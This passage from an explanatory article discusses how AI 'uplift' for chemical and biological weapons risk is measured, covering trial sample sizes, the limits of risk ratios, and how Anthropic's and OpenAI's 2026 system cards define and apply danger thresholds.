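METR (2026) published the conclusions of a researcher who helped run the trial. The result surprised most of the specialists and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial found that AI adds 15 percentage points to the success rate, that baseline would make the finding easier to interpret.

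METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Outsiders might also build better tools on top of the same models. On the other hand, the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks. The models are now several generations old, so the trial provides little evidence of what a novice could do with current ones.

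### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the difference that the trial has to detect. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with AI, each group needs roughly

8.6 × [ *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

people. The factor of 8.6 corresponds to the standard that Hong and colleagues chose, a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

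If AI really doubles the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the expression in square brackets is about 0.176 and the squared difference is about 0.0044. The trial would then need about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total, which is more than four times as many as took part.

Detecting METR's hypothetical 15-point gain from the same baseline would take only about 90 people per group. For the two threefold uplifts at the start of this section, the formula gives about 840 people per group for the rise from 1% to 3% and about 7 for the rise from 30% to 90%. The formula is too rough for groups that small, so a careful researcher would use more than 7. Readers therefore cannot tell from "a threefold uplift" alone how much evidence the claim needs.

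Hong and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies as pilots with ten people or fewer, short studies, or both. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), defines "real uplift" without a ratio: AI must raise an untrained person's skill until that person can competently do a complex technical task. A ratio of three would not meet this definition if everyone still did the work badly.

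Larger trials are possible but slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology benchmark, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it ran. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide.

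### Thresholds in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic now divides its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in two. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new and far more destructive ones. Both are still defined in words, not numbers. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that, on a very literal reading, many models already give expert teams "significant help" because they make people more productive in general. Anthropic interprets CB-2 as requiring a much larger change, similar to having constant access to a world-leading expert.

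The card also reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol. The grading covered 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The control group had only six people.

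These absolute figures are more informative than a ratio. "35% fewer critical failures than with the previous model" would be correct, but it would leave out that the average protocol still had four mistakes, any one of which would have ruined it.

The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies mainly on expert ratings and automated tests. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Only three chemistry experts took part. Two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. On two automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80.

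None of these ratings and scores measures uplift directly, because there was no control group. In another exercise, on protecting crops, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But all five teams had the model, so nobody tested that belief.

OpenAI also relies on thresholds stated in words. It treated GPT-5's thinking model as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same classification. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That threshold concerns what a model can do without a person guiding each step, so a comparison with unaided people is less relevant.

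Once a company treats a model as dangerous, it has less reason to measure uplift. Anthropic said in its February report that it reserves its expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the right level of safeguards is still in doubt. The report is about Opus 4.6, but it lists the planning result from Opus 4. This policy is sensible for choosing safeguards, but it leaves the public with little evidence on how much the strongest models help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its decision not to place Claude Mythos 5 above CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A trial with a control group would be most useful in a case like this.

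### Small changes and extreme harm

A risk difference of two percentage points may matter if each success is a catastrophe. If 100 groups attempted an attack, raising their success rate from 1% to 3% would mean two more successful attacks, and either might start a pandemic. Anthropic argues in the February report that even a "relatively modest" increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority. The expected harm depends on the risk difference, the number of attempts and the damage from each success. An uplift trial measures only the risk difference, but AI could also increase the number of attempts by making success seem more likely.

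There is also a reasonable case for using ratios. Real attackers would have to do much more than the participants in a trial, so their success rate without AI is probably far lower than 6.6%, and a difference of several percentage points could not simply carry over to them. A ratio might, if AI multiplies everyone's chances by about the same factor, but no trial has tested that assumption. Ratios also compound over the stages of a project. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that AI would multiply success on the three core tasks by about 1.1, 1.5 and 1.5, which together would more than double the share of people who completed all three.

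Ratios are least reliable when success is rare, which is also when the largest possible ratio is highest. If one of 76 people succeeds without AI and three of 77 succeed with it, the ratio is about 3, but this reflects a difference of only two people, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 28. If nobody succeeded without AI, a single success with it would make the ratio infinite.

With such wide intervals, a trial may miss a dangerous increase, so a company can't wait for a statistically significant result before it acts. The upper end of the interval matters more than usual when the harm would be extreme. But almost no small trial can rule out a large increase, so acting on the upper end alone would restrict nearly every model, including for scientists with legitimate questions. METR recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It considers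 a few months of higher risk between trials tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. A company can no longer do so once it has released a model for anyone to download.
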